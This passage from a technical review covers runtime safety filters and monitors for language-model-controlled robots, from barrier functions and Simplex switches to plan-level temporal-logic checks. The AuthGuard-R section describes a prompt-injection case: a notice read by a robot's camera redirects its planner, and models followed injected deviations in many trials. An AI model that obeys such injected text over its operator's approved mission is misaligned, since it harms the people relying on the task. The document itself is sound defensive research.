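|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m | 1.00 m | +2 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 0.75 m | 0.50 m | 0 |
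| 0.50 m | 0.25 m | −1 m/s² |
| 0.25 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

If the navigation skill commands a constant speed, the filter does not intervene until the gap is 0.75 metres, then begins braking gently. A switching design would let the robot continue until the gap is about 0.25 metres, plus the 2 centimetres it covers during the period and delay, then brake as hard as it can. A larger γ makes the filter intervene later and brake harder. How often a filter intervenes therefore depends on α as well as on the size of the safe set.

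The filter may also find no acceptable command. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, point out that the quadratic program can have no solution when the safety condition conflicts with the limits of the actuators. Suppose the designer had used the gap itself as the barrier, h = p. Acceleration affects the gap only through its second derivative, so the filter has to constrain that instead, with a rule such as u ≤ 4p − 4v. If a box falls 0.4 metres in front of the robot at 1 metre per second, this rule requires braking at 2.4 metres per second squared. The brakes can reach only 2, although that is enough to stop the robot in 0.25 metres. The barrier with the stopping distance built in requires only 1.4 here. Mousavi and colleagues derive tests for linear systems that show in advance where such conflicts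 can arise. For other systems, the designer at least has to specify what the robot does when the solver finds no solution.

A filter can also work as designed and still keep the robot from completing its task. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes experiments in which a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. The filters corrected 12 joint targets 50 times a second, and the researchers tested each filter in 1,000 simulated attempts. The robot rarely completed the jump with a filter designed only to avoid failure. It succeeded far more often with one that also kept a safe crossing and landing possible. But that filter has to include the goal, so someone has to revise it when the task changes, and a language-model planner may change the task every few seconds.

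### Black-Box Simplex

The classical design needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with a check while the machine is running. Their decision module always stores a sequence of commands that it has already found safe. Each cycle has four steps:

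1. The untrusted controller proposes its next command.
2. A second controller, which nobody has verified either, adds further commands meant to bring the machine to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence, or computes reachable sets if the machine's behaviour is uncertain. It accepts the sequence only if the machine stays safe throughout and would remain safe if the last command were repeated forever.
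4. An accepted sequence replaces the stored one. The machine then carries out the first command of whichever sequence is stored, and the module deletes that command.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving at 1 metre per second and a crate is 0.265 metres ahead. The skill proposes one more cycle at the same speed, and the second controller adds 50 braking commands, which take half a second. The sequence needs 0.26 metres, so the module accepts it and the robot moves forward 1 centimetre. In the next cycle, the same proposal again needs 0.26 metres, but only 0.255 metres are left. The module rejects it, and the robot carries out the 50 stored braking commands, stopping half a centimetre from the crate.

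The safety proof is a short induction. The machine starts with a safe stored sequence, and the module only ever replaces it with another safe one, so a safe sequence is always available whatever the two controllers do. This proof would also hold for a module that rejected every proposal, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, that the untrusted controller keeps full control under three conditions: its commands always leave a way to safety, the second controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. In one of their simulations, neural networks flew 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two collided without the architecture, while all 15 kept 1,500 feet apart with it.

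This approach makes it easier to interrupt a skill halfway. The designer of the delivery robot no longer has to prove that one routine can end a pour safely from every stage. The second controller can propose an ending for the current stage, such as turning the bottle upright and then braking, which the module then checks. But the check covers only what the model of the machine includes. If the model leaves out the liquid, the module can approve an ending that spills it.

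Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues extend the design to groups of machines in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* and describe its limitations. Engineers have to supply an initial safe sequence, which should be much easier than proving a whole fallback controller safe. They also need an accurate model of the machine, and the check has to finish in time. If a check is late, the stored sequence takes over and keeps the machine safe, but frequent late checks degrade its performance.

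### Systems that put the check under a language model

Researchers who defend robots against attacks on their language models have focused on protections near the actuators. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, collected 61 records of defences up to mid-August 2026 and found that they were especially concentrated on action-level and runtime protection.

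In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o steer small robots to a target. On a simulated TurtleBot3, a wheeled robot, the model received the position, laser distances and distance to the goal as text. It returned the next three pairs of forward speed and turn rate, which are one step above the commands to individual wheels. A safety layer then computed the reachable set, meaning everywhere the robot might go under those commands. It did this without equations for the robot, using 600 steps of noisy motion data the team recorded in an empty environment. If the reachable set touched an obstacle, the layer adjusted the commands step by step to move the set away. If it found no safe version within one time step, the robot fell back on its previous safe plan, which ended in a stop. The safety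 proof is essentially the induction used in Black-Box Simplex.

The check took from 0.04 seconds (three obstacles, three planned steps) to 0.22 seconds (five obstacles, ten steps). Hafez and colleagues report no collisions in any of these conditions. The real JetRacer, a small model car, also avoided obstacles in their laboratory. But their algorithm runs the check only once per GPT-4o answer, which is at most 1.5 times a second. This is adequate for the static obstacles they assume. If a person walks in after an approval, the robot does not check again until the model replies, so the check would need to run on its own clock before the algorithm could protect people.

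*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses reachable sets to filter a language model's proposals for a self-driving car. The model reads a text description of the traffic and ranks pairs of manoeuvres, such as stopping while staying in lane. Software translates each pair into a logical formula, adds formalised traffic rules, and computes which positions and speeds the car can reach while satisfying both and avoiding the predicted positions of other vehicles. It drops a pair if that set becomes empty before the end of the planning horizon. The car takes the best-ranked pair that remains, or follows a fail-safe trajectory if none remains or the model answers too late. Lin and colleagues tested the design in simulation with off-the-shelf and fine-tuned models. They stress that the guarantee depends on how accurately the software predicts the other traffic.

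The two systems use reachable sets in opposite ways, though both compute sets that are somewhat too large because exact ones are impractical. Hafez and colleagues' set contains everywhere the robot might go under one plan, so an oversized set only makes the check stricter. Lin and colleagues' set contains the safe options still open to the car. If this oversized set is empty, the car has no safe option, but a non-empty set does not guarantee a safe path that the car can follow. A trajectory planner still has to find one, which is another reason to keep the fail-safe trajectory ready.

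*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFER, a system for teams of robots that uses barrier functions beneath a task plan written by a language model. A second language model reviews the plan for hazards and lists constraints such as "Robot 1 must not collide with table A", which a parser turns into barrier functions for a filter of the kind described above. In the hardware test, two KUKA arms on mobile bases put a spray can into a box, and one arm drew back when a person approached. Khan and colleagues report 47% fewer safety violations with GPT-4o and 77.5% fewer with DeepSeek-R1. But a language model counted those violations in written plans on a benchmark, so the figures measure the effect of reviewing the plans. The only evidence for the filter is the hardware demonstration.

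Some designs check the command but have no fallback of this kind. In *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025), a validator checks each control signal from the language model against distances measured by laser. If it rejects the signal, it calls the model again, until it reaches a limit on failures. The software in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) tests whether an arm can carry out a model's proposed motion targets, and returns the reasons if none passes. Calling the model again can improve the next command, but the robot still needs a safe way to wait for it.

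### The case for the lowest layer

The strongest argument for a switch at the actuators is that every physical error has to pass through them. A planner may misread an image, follow a malicious instruction or report a doorway that isn't there, but it can cause a collision only through motor commands. Du and Chan write that safety filters limit the effect of a language model's error whatever its origin. Such a switch matters more if models start to command robots directly, as GPT-6 Astra did in Qin and colleagues' tests, because there may then be no written plan to inspect.

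The switch can also be small and run at the control rate while the planner is still generating its answer. For the delivery robot, the decision rule is one inequality in two measured quantities, which an engineer can test exhaustively or prove correct. As in the classical design, the proof does not depend on how the untrusted component works, so an operator can replace one language model with another without redoing the proof. Hobbs and colleagues likewise design their filter to be completely independent of the primary controller, which can then be devoted to the mission.

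Du and Chan add an argument from control theory, treating the language model as a slow supervisor that sets a parameter of a fast controller, such as a target speed. If an error of size δ in the parameter changes the motor command by at most L times δ, the error acts as a bounded disturbance, and engineers have long known how to build control loops that tolerate those. Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem, and they say the lack of formal stability proofs is the field's central open problem. The template suits small numerical errors, such as a target speed that is slightly too high, better than wrong discrete choices, such as picking the wrong room.

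In the systems Du and Chan survey, guarantees weaken as the language model moves closer to the fast control loop. They find proof-level guarantees where a model writes industrial control code that other tools verify before use, but essentially none for RT-2, a model that outputs robot actions directly. This supports keeping the language model high in the stack, above a conventional controller, but it does not show that one check at the bottom is enough.

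### What the guarantee depends on

The first requirement is a trustworthy estimate of the state. If the delivery robot's measured gap can be off by 5 centimetres and its measured speed by 0.1 metres per second, the switch has to start braking at 0.35 metres instead of 0.25. Braking earlier allows for a known error, but not for a glass door that the laser scanner misses altogether. The hardware tests avoided much of this difficulty by using equipment that a laboratory corridor lacks. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked Hafez and colleagues' model car, while Khan and colleagues used a camera tracking system, markers on the objects and a tracking helmet on each person. These tests show that the filters can work with good measurements, but they provide little evidence about the measurements a delivery robot would get.

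The model of the machine also has to be right. If a crate of bottles makes the robot a quarter heavier and the braking force stays the same, its deceleration a falls from 2 to 1.6 metres per second squared and the stopping distance rises from 0.25 to 0.31 metres. The proof may still hold when the language model is replaced, but fail when the load is heavier or the floor is wet. Hafez and colleagues avoid writing equations, but they must assume that their recorded data cover the robot's behaviour well enough to bound the error.

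Finally, every command to the motors must pass through the switch. If a manufacturer's interface accepts only destinations, the buyer cannot correct wheel speeds and has to rely on the manufacturer's protection or on limits in the device drivers.

### When the filter learns to see

A switch that uses a neural network to interpret the scene may not be independent of the planner. Suppose the planner steers toward a person in one encounter out of 1,000, and the switch misses a person equally often. If the two failures are unrelated, they coincide once in a million encounters. If both components get their list of people from the same vision network, one missed detection can cause both failures, and they may coincide in close to one encounter out of 1,000. The designer should therefore look for any single fault that could make the planner choose a dangerous command and the switch approve it.

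A brake with its own laser scanner does well on this test because a misread camera image does not affect it. Hafez and colleagues' arrangement does less well if the safety layer takes its obstacles from the same scanner that supplies GPT-4o's prompt, because any obstacle missing from the scan is then missing from both. SAFER is weaker still when its barriers come from a language model's text. If the reviewing model omits a person, the filter correctly enforces its other constraints but does not protect that person. A designer can address this by setting the essential barriers in advance, such as joint limits and distance from people, and letting the language model add barriers but never remove or loosen them. The added barriers can still cause false stops or leave the filter with no permitted command.

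Nobody can write a formula for some hazards, such as spilling, so engineers have little choice but to learn the barrier. They train a classifier on observations labelled as failures and derive the filter from it. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a yes-or-no label barely changes until failure is close, so the filter cannot distinguish better actions from worse ones until the last moment. In one of the paper's examples, a filter prevents a spill but also stops the robot from lifting the bag. Smoother training signals can help, but the safe set is still a network's estimate, and the barrier condition protects people only to the extent that the estimate is correct.

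More recent filters accept their rule in words. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) kept a robot arm to such rules "to a meaningful extent" without simply avoiding every object in the scene. It can cover hazards that distances and speeds do not describe, but someone has to supply the right rule. If the planner writes it, a misunderstood instruction can make both the plan and the rule wrong.

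## Harms a switch at the actuators cannot see

Even if the filters at the delivery robot's wheels and arm have exact measurements, a correct model of the brakes and enough time to finish every check, the robot can still hand a blood sample to the wrong technician. The gripper closes, lifts and releases just as it would in a correct delivery, so the filters cannot detect the harm. Such harms have five main causes. For some, a designer can give the filters the missing information, but for others no motor command would help even then.

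### Five causes

The planner may choose the wrong object or the wrong recipient. Suppose two tubes from different patients stand 4 centimetres apart in a rack. The order is for the tube on the left, and the planner directs the arm to the one on the right. The joint angles record a reach to the right, but they would be the same if a technician had racked the tubes the other way round and the arm had fetched the correct sample.

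Other harms come from steps that are each acceptable on their own. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. If the robot served the coffee first and poured the bleach afterwards, it might just be cleaning a dirty cup. Even the original order is harmless if someone rinses the cup in between. Altaweel and colleagues wrote 91 harmful behaviours and inserted them into ordinary household plans. In their hardest plans, at least five harmless steps separate the harmful ones. At the delivery robot's rate of one step every 5 seconds, that is a gap of at least 25 seconds, while the switch at the wheels checks only the next half second or so, which is the time the robot needs to brake.

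A place can be off limits even when there is nothing in it to hit. A laboratory might bar the robot from the cell-culture room after it has been in the animal house, because its wheels could carry contamination. The door is open and the floor is clear, so the braking margin never shrinks. This is the easiest of the five causes to handle at the wheels. The designer draws a line across the doorway on the robot's map and treats it as an obstacle, and the braking formula applies unchanged. But some higher layer has to activate the line after each visit to the animal house and remove it once someone has cleaned the wheels.

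The robot can also lose the means to finish safely, a little at a time. Suppose a sample must reach a freezer within 10 minutes. The freezer is 300 metres away, which takes 5 minutes at 1 metre per second, so the robot has 5 minutes to spare. The planner adds two errands of 2 minutes 40 seconds each. After the first, 2 minutes 20 seconds are left. During the second, the sample passes the point where the robot could still save it, minutes before the deadline. The margin here is

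m = T − d/v,

where T is the time left, d the distance to the freezer and v the speed. It has the same form as the braking margin. The switch at the wheels has neither T nor d. Its one remedy is to stop the robot, which uses up the margin at one second per second.

Finally, harm can come from not acting. Suppose a freezer fails at night and the robot should carry its trays to a spare one, but the planner answers "wait" every 5 seconds. The motor record looks the same as on an ordinary quiet night. Because the robot is stationary, its braking margin equals its distance from the nearest object and stays positive indefinitely. The classical fallback of stopping the robot does not help, because the harm comes from the robot not moving.

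### A driving test with faulty missions

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, compared switches at two layers under the same faults. Their June 2026 study used highway-env, a driving simulator, and gave the car a mission with required checkpoints, a goal, restricted regions and a fuel budget. They then introduced three types of fault into the high-level commands:

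- a checkpoint fault makes the car reach a required checkpoint late or skip it;
- a restricted-zone fault takes it close to a forbidden region or through it;
- a future-infeasibility fault delays it until the remaining budget may no longer cover the mission.

Each fault ranged from mild to severe. Some persisted and others partly cleared up.

Tsai and Hariri's own monitor checks each proposed command against two sets of states. In the first, the car has enough distance from other vehicles, enough time before a possible collision and enough room on the road. The second contains the states from which the car can still complete the mission, so it extends the idea of recoverable states from braking to whole journeys. The monitor predicts several steps ahead under that command and accepts it only if every predicted state lies in both sets. Otherwise a fallback slows the car and keeps it in its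 lane.

They compared six configurations, with 108 simulated runs each, under the same traffic, layouts and fault schedules.

| Configuration | Mission success | Mission faults detected | Restricted-zone violations | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Mission monitor, current state only | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 30.3 |
| Vehicle monitor with prediction | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 2.8 |
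| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 49.6 |
| Simplex at vehicle level | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mission and vehicle monitor with prediction | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 5.4 |

The 95% intervals on the success rates are ±0.08 or ±0.09, so the first five configurations are hard to tell apart, but the gap between 0.44 and 0.73 is well outside that range. The Simplex switch did respond to local driving risks. It detected no mission faults, and by design it could not have, because it has no data on checkpoints, zones or fuel. The experiment estimated how this affects mission success, and with these faults, adding the switch did not increase the number of missions completed.

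The mission monitor that checks only the current state detected 41% of the faults and called the fallback about 30 times per run, yet the success rate was the same as with no monitor. It often intervened only after the mission had deteriorated, so a monitor can have the right information and still fail the time test. The length of the prediction matters for the same reason. When Tsai and Hariri varied it, success was 0.52 with one step of look-ahead, 0.72 with four and 0.73 with eight. The detection rate fell from 0.97 to 0.75 as the look-ahead grew, so a designer shouldn't judge such a monitor by detections alone.

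Tsai and Hariri analyzed 30 failed runs under the best configuration. The fallback took over in all 30 but was not enough, while detection was late or missing in only 9. A car that slows down and stays in its lane can avoid a crash, but it cannot go back for a missed checkpoint. Vehicle safety also failed in 24 of the 30 runs, so a system with a mission check still needs a good switch at the actuators. Tsai and Hariri recommend adding stronger recovery control and replanning.

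The monitor also rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands in runs without faults, depending on the look-ahead. These rates may come from very few runs, since every success rate reported with them is a multiple of one sixth.

The planner in the main comparison was rule-based, so the result is about where the check is placed, not about language models. In a pilot of 36 runs per method, a small neural network trained for highway driving supplied the commands instead. It succeeded in 28% of runs on its own, 25% with a vehicle-level switch and 75% with the mission-level monitor. The pattern held for this learned source of commands, but the study did not test a planner that reads instructions. Mission success is also broader than safety, because a skipped checkpoint may hurt no one. Restricted-zone violations are a closer measure of harm, and the mission-level monitor halved them but did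 not eliminate them.

### Safe actions that nobody authorised

A monitor can predict a mission budget, but whether a recipient is wrong depends on what someone asked for. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, September 2026), a proposal for robots with language-model planners, therefore separates two properties, either of which an action can have without the other. An action is *safe* if it is acceptable in the current physical state, and *authorised* if it falls within the mission that an operator approved.

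In their example, a hospital robot must carry a package of medicine from the pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a notice that Station 101 is closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine or out of date. The planner treats it as a change of orders and produces a safe route to Station 103. A collision monitor would not stop the robot, because the route is safe, but the operator approved a delivery to Station 101.

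AuthGuard-R puts a second gate beside the safety gate. Before the robot starts, the operator confirms a structured mission and signs it cryptographically. The mission lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits, conditions on the robot's state and an expiry time. Software converts each action from the planner into a standard form, and the second gate compares it with the mission field by field. The robot carries out an action only if both gates accept it. The second gate also tracks where each piece of information came from. Text that a camera reads can inform the planner, but it cannot replace a signed destination. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator signs a new mission.

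Chepuri and Srivastava first tested 11 unauthorised actions designed to be physically acceptable, along with 7 legitimate ones. The safety gate alone accepted all 18. With the authorisation gate added, the 11 unauthorised actions were rejected and the 7 legitimate ones were still accepted. They then tried to make two language models depart from their missions in 240 trials. The models followed the injected deviation in 109 trials, and the authorisation gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, followed the deviation in 23 of its 120 trials, and the open-source Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of its 120. A designer who relied on the planner's own judgement would therefore get very different protection depending on the model.

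The results are preliminary because the trials took place in a symbolic action pipeline, without a robot or a full simulator, and included only seven legitimate actions, too few to estimate how often the gate would obstruct normal work. The gate's perfect score follows from its fixed rules, which reject every unauthorised action that they cover and that reaches the gate in an accurate form. Early on, the gate allowed an unintended return to base because the policy lacked the condition that the robot should return only when its battery was low. It rejected the same action once that condition was added.

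Like any check on symbols, the gate can also fail when the symbols are wrong. If the robot's software reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, the gate can approve a delivery to the wrong person. Chepuri and Srivastava list repeated false warnings that keep a robot stopped among the threats to a mission, but a gate does not solve this problem because it can only accept or refuse what the planner proposes. Their gate refuses by default when information is missing or the gate itself fails, which can also stop the robot. They suggest approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as moving to a marked safe position or calling for help.

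### Teaching the low layer what things mean

Mission rules and authorisations are handled above the level of the motors, but a designer might prefer to build their meaning into the filter at the motors. The filter would stay fast and keep its authority over every command, and it would also have information about what the objects are. Two lines of research do this for rules such as "no open liquid above electronics". One represents the rule as a region of space, and the other learns it from images of failures.

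#### From a rule to a shape

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter for a robot arm that either a person or a learned policy controls. It turns common-sense rules into constraints on motion in four steps:

1. Software combines 50 to 200 colour-and-depth images into a three-dimensional map and labels each object in it.
2. GPT-4o receives the name of the object in the gripper and the name of an object in the scene. It judges whether a particular spatial relationship between them is unsafe. For a cup of water and a laptop, "above" is unsafe. Further prompts establish whether the arm should be especially cautious and whether it may rotate what it holds.
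3. For "above", the software extends the laptop's outline upward beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth closed shape around the resulting column.
4. The shape becomes a barrier function, and a quadratic program of the kind described earlier makes the smallest change to the joint speeds that keeps the gripper out of the column.

In the simplest case, the shape is an ellipsoid. Its barrier is

h = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)² − 1,

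where x, y and z give the gripper's position relative to the centre and a, b and c are the ellipsoid's half-widths. The barrier is zero on the surface and positive outside. The full version has extra exponents that make the shape boxier. The filter lets h fall by at most h² per second, or a quarter of that when the language model has called for caution.

Suppose the half-width a is 20 centimetres and a cup is approaching along the x axis. At 30 centimetres from the centre, h is 1.25 and the cup may approach at about 10 centimetres per second. At 25 centimetres, h is 0.56 and the limit is 2.5 centimetres per second. With caution, both limits drop to a quarter. If the arm is holding a dry sponge, the filter leaves out the column and only has to avoid hitting the laptop.

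Brunke and colleagues recorded 40 trajectories, with a person controlling the arm, for each of three methods: no filter, a filter that enforced only collision avoidance and joint limits, and a semantic filter. They measured the share of time steps that broke any semantic or geometric constraint. With a cup of water near books, the shares were 70%, 65% and zero, respectively. With a lit candle near a laptop and books, they were 65%, 51% and zero. The semantic filter had no violations in any of the eight combinations of scene and held object.

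Those zeros show that the filter enforces the rules it receives. Brunke and colleagues tested separately whether the rules are right, using a set of more than 50 constraints. When GPT-4o judged one relationship at a time, it found 99% of the constraints, but 40% of those it proposed were unnecessary. The team had also adjusted the prompt until it reached their target accuracy on the validation set, so the model may do worse on new objects. Unnecessary rules cause false stops, which are usually better than getting a laptop wet but can prevent work on a crowded bench.

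The filter limits tilt less strictly than position. A hard limit on rotation might leave the quadratic program without a solution, so Brunke and colleagues only penalise rotation. With this penalty, the gripper's median rotation speed was 75% lower when it held a cup than when it held a sponge, but the program can still allow some tilt when other constraints require it. All the scenes were static except for what the robot moved.

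#### From images of failure to a safety value

Some failures are hard to describe with shapes. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) use the example of an open bag of sweets, which may spill, depending on where and how quickly the arm lifts it. They start with a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a set of numbers z, called the latent state, and predicts how z changes with each action. People label images that show a spill, and a classifier ℓ learns to give negative values to latent states that correspond to failures and positive values to the rest.

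The classifier only recognises a spill that has already happened. To find the moment when a spill becomes unavoidable, Nakamura and colleagues compute a safety value V. In its simplest form it satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. The maximum picks the most promising action, and the minimum retains the worst value along the way. V is negative if the robot has already failed or will fail whatever it does. For example, a bag may still look intact, with ℓ = 0.8. If even the best next action leads to a state with V = −0.2, the current value is also −0.2, and the spill is unavoidable.

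The filter predicts the state after each proposed action and allows the action if V in that state is above a small threshold. Otherwise, a learned safety policy takes over. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one unsafe sequence of actions, V turned negative at step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip. The classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 attempts, a block fell 20% of the time with the filter, compared with 36% without it.

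For the real arm, the team recorded 1,300 trajectories, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. They tested the filter with a policy that had learned a bad way to grasp the bag. The policy spilled sweets in 73.4% of runs without the filter (about 11 of 15) and 26.4% with it (about 4 of 15). Three of those four failures lost a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it. The filter also worked on bags of the same brand in other colours, but it failed on two kinds of bag from another brand, which were stiffer and held sweets that moved differently.

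With this method, the rule about liquids and electronics depends on which images people label as failures. If they label only images of a wet laptop, V will allow the arm to hold a full cup above the laptop as long as it can still avoid a spill. To enforce the stricter rule of Brunke and colleagues, people have to label every image of an open cup above a laptop as a failure. The first labelling interferes less with the robot's work but relies more on the world model's predictions about liquids. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so its training data must include some failures. They give no formal assurance for their implementation, because the world model, the classifier and V can each be wrong.

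#### What these filters still miss

Both methods deal with harms that arise from the objects in front of the robot. Their coverage of the five causes is uneven.

| Cause | Semantic filter with labelled objects | Filter learned from images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or recipient | not covered | not covered |
| Harmful combination or order | covered if the labels reveal the danger | covered if images reveal the danger and training included it |
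| Forbidden place | covered if someone supplies the region | covered only if the place looks different |
| Slow loss of the means to finish | not covered | not covered |
| Harm from not acting | not covered | not covered |

These filters can catch a harmful combination only while the evidence for it is in view. Brunke and colleagues' language model can assess a cup of water beside a laptop because its prompt names both. But the labelling software labels a cup that once held bleach simply as a cup, and Nakamura and colleagues' world model for the real arm bases its predictions on the last three frames. Either filter would need a record of what the cup had held, which has to come from whatever keeps track of the robot's earlier steps.

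People can state a rule about forbidden places while the robot is running. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a navigation filter that converts free-form instructions into predefined constraint templates, locates the mentioned objects and regions in 3D, and enforces the resulting constraints on the robot's motion. Filters learned from images are less flexible. Nakamura and colleagues have to recompute V for each additional constraint. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* takes its rule in words, but it transferred only partially to constraints absent from its training data. Giving the rule directly to the robot's control policy is no substitute for a filter, because the same paper found that such instructions can have little effect on the policy's actions.

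A designer could also pass the order, the deadline and the remaining distance to a filter at the motors. The filter could then detect that the arm is reaching for the wrong tube and stop it before the gripper closes. It could also compute the freezer margin m, but braking would only delay the robot further. The robot has to drop the second errand and drive to the freezer, and a filter can't make that change to the plan by correcting a wheel speed.

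Making the smallest correction to a command does not help when the harm comes from not acting. If the planner outputs "wait", the proposed speed is zero, and if standing still breaks none of the filter's constraints, the filter leaves the speed at zero.

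## Building a switch at the plan

A switch at the plan reads the steps by name before the robot carries them out, so it can drop an errand or swap the order of two deliveries, which a filter at the motors cannot do. But the switch is one more component to build and maintain, so a designer may ask whether a capable planner would avoid harmful plans without it.

### How often workable plans are dangerous

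Planners often overlook dangers even when nobody is trying to trick them. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, April 2026) measured this with DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks. In one example, a person asks a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. The robot can leave the knife on the table, where the child can reach it, or take a few more steps and put it in a drawer.

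Each task describes the robot's possible actions, the conditions they require, and their effects in PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems. A second version, which the model never receives, adds a danger counter d that starts at zero and rises when the robot takes certain actions in the wrong state, such as placing the knife on a table near a child. The model receives the fact that the child is near the table but has to infer the danger.

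A validator then works through the model's plan symbolically. The plan is *feasible* if the robot can carry out every action in order and reach the goal. A feasible plan is *safe* if d is still zero at the end. The validator contains no language model, so it always gives the same result for the same plan.

Zhang and colleagues ran 23 models on 1,044 of the tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a feasible plan for only 0.4% of them but produced a dangerous plan for more than 28%. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best safety rate, yet nearly one in five of its feasible plans was dangerous. More than half of the feasible plans from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were dangerous.

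These rates are higher than a designer should expect on ordinary tasks, because Zhang and colleagues chose the 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found difficult. Even on a sample of the remaining tasks, though, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Mistral Large produced safe, feasible plans only 60% and 64% of the time. The main comparison used models available in November 2025, and newer ones may do better.

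Larger models were only slightly better than smaller ones at avoiding danger. Among 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of feasible plans by 26.8 percentage points, but it raised the share of plans, feasible or not, that avoided danger by only 4.5 points. The share of tasks that a model completed safely was close to the product of these two shares, so once nearly all of a model's plans are feasible, it can complete more tasks safely only by avoiding more dangers. Irrelevant actions also made planning less safe. When Zhang and colleagues added them to 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini still produced feasible plans almost every time, but its safety rate fell by 22.9 points.

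Every danger in DESPITE is a condition on symbols, so a monitor that checked the plan against the hidden rules could catch all of them. A real laboratory has no such rules on file, so someone has to write them in a form that software can check.

### From a rule to a formula

Many switches at the plan use *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, a notation for statements about the order of events. It combines simple statements about single steps with operators such as these:

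- G φ, "always φ", means that φ holds at every step. "Never φ" is therefore G ¬φ.
- F φ, "eventually φ", means that φ holds at some later step or at the current one.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it.
- φ W ψ, the weak form of "until", also allows ψ never to happen, as long as φ holds throughout.

The delivery robot must not carry contamination from the animal house into the cell-culture room. Let *animal*, *culture* and *clean* stand for the steps goto(animal house), goto(cell-culture room) and clean(wheels), where the last one drives the robot over a cleaning mat. The rule is

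G (animal → (¬culture W clean)).

Whenever the robot goes to the animal house, it must stay out of the cell-culture room until it has cleaned its wheels.

The choice between the two forms of "until" is easy to get wrong. With U in place of W, any plan that visits the animal house would have to include a wheel cleaning, even if the robot went straight back to its dock. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026), a framework for checking plans from language models, gives the example of a driver who must have visited cities C and D before going to G. Its formula is G(¬g U (c ∧ d)), where each lowercase letter means that the driver has already reached that city. The formula works in this example because G is one of the destinations. On a trip that did not include G, it would still require visits to C and D.

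The formula also has to refer to real places. "Do not carry contamination into clean areas" names no rooms, so software cannot compare it with a plan. Somebody has to find the animal house and the clean rooms on the robot's map and write a formula for each combination. If the laboratory opens a second cell-culture room, the old formula does not cover it. The formula also cannot cover the route the robot takes during a step such as goto(room 3), because the plan does not show that route.

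### Running a plan through an automaton

Standard software turns the formula into an *automaton*, which reads the plan one step at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The contamination rule needs three:

- In the *clean* state, goto(animal house) moves the automaton to *contaminated*. Other steps change nothing.
- In the *contaminated* state, clean(wheels) moves it back to *clean*, and goto(cell-culture room) moves it to *violated*.
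- No step leads out of the *violated* state.

A plan satisfies the rule if the automaton finishes in either the *clean* or the *contaminated* state. Suppose a technician asks the robot to bring blood samples from the animal house to bench 2 and then take growth medium to the cell-culture room.

| Step in the plan | State after the step |
|---|---|
| (start) | clean |
| 1. goto(animal house) | contaminated |
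| 2. pick(blood samples) | contaminated |
| 3. goto(bench 2) | contaminated |
| 4. place(blood samples) | contaminated |
| 5. pick(growth medium) | contaminated |
| 6. goto(cell-culture room) | violated |
| 7. place(growth medium) | violated |

The number of harmless steps between the first and the sixth makes no difference, because the automaton's state keeps the one relevant fact. The image-based filters at the motors lacked this memory.

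If the planner submits the whole plan in advance, the monitor can reject it before the robot leaves the dock. With the whole plan, the monitor can also check rules that contain "eventually", such as a requirement that the robot eventually return to the dock. Schneider's monitors could not enforce such rules on a running program, but a written plan has a last step, so the monitor can reject a plan that doesn't end at the dock. Even if the plan includes the return, the robot may still fail to make it.

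If the planner chooses one step at a time, the monitor keeps the automaton's state between decisions and checks each new step. The monitor would still block step 6, but by then the robot would be holding the growth medium and have no permitted place to take it.

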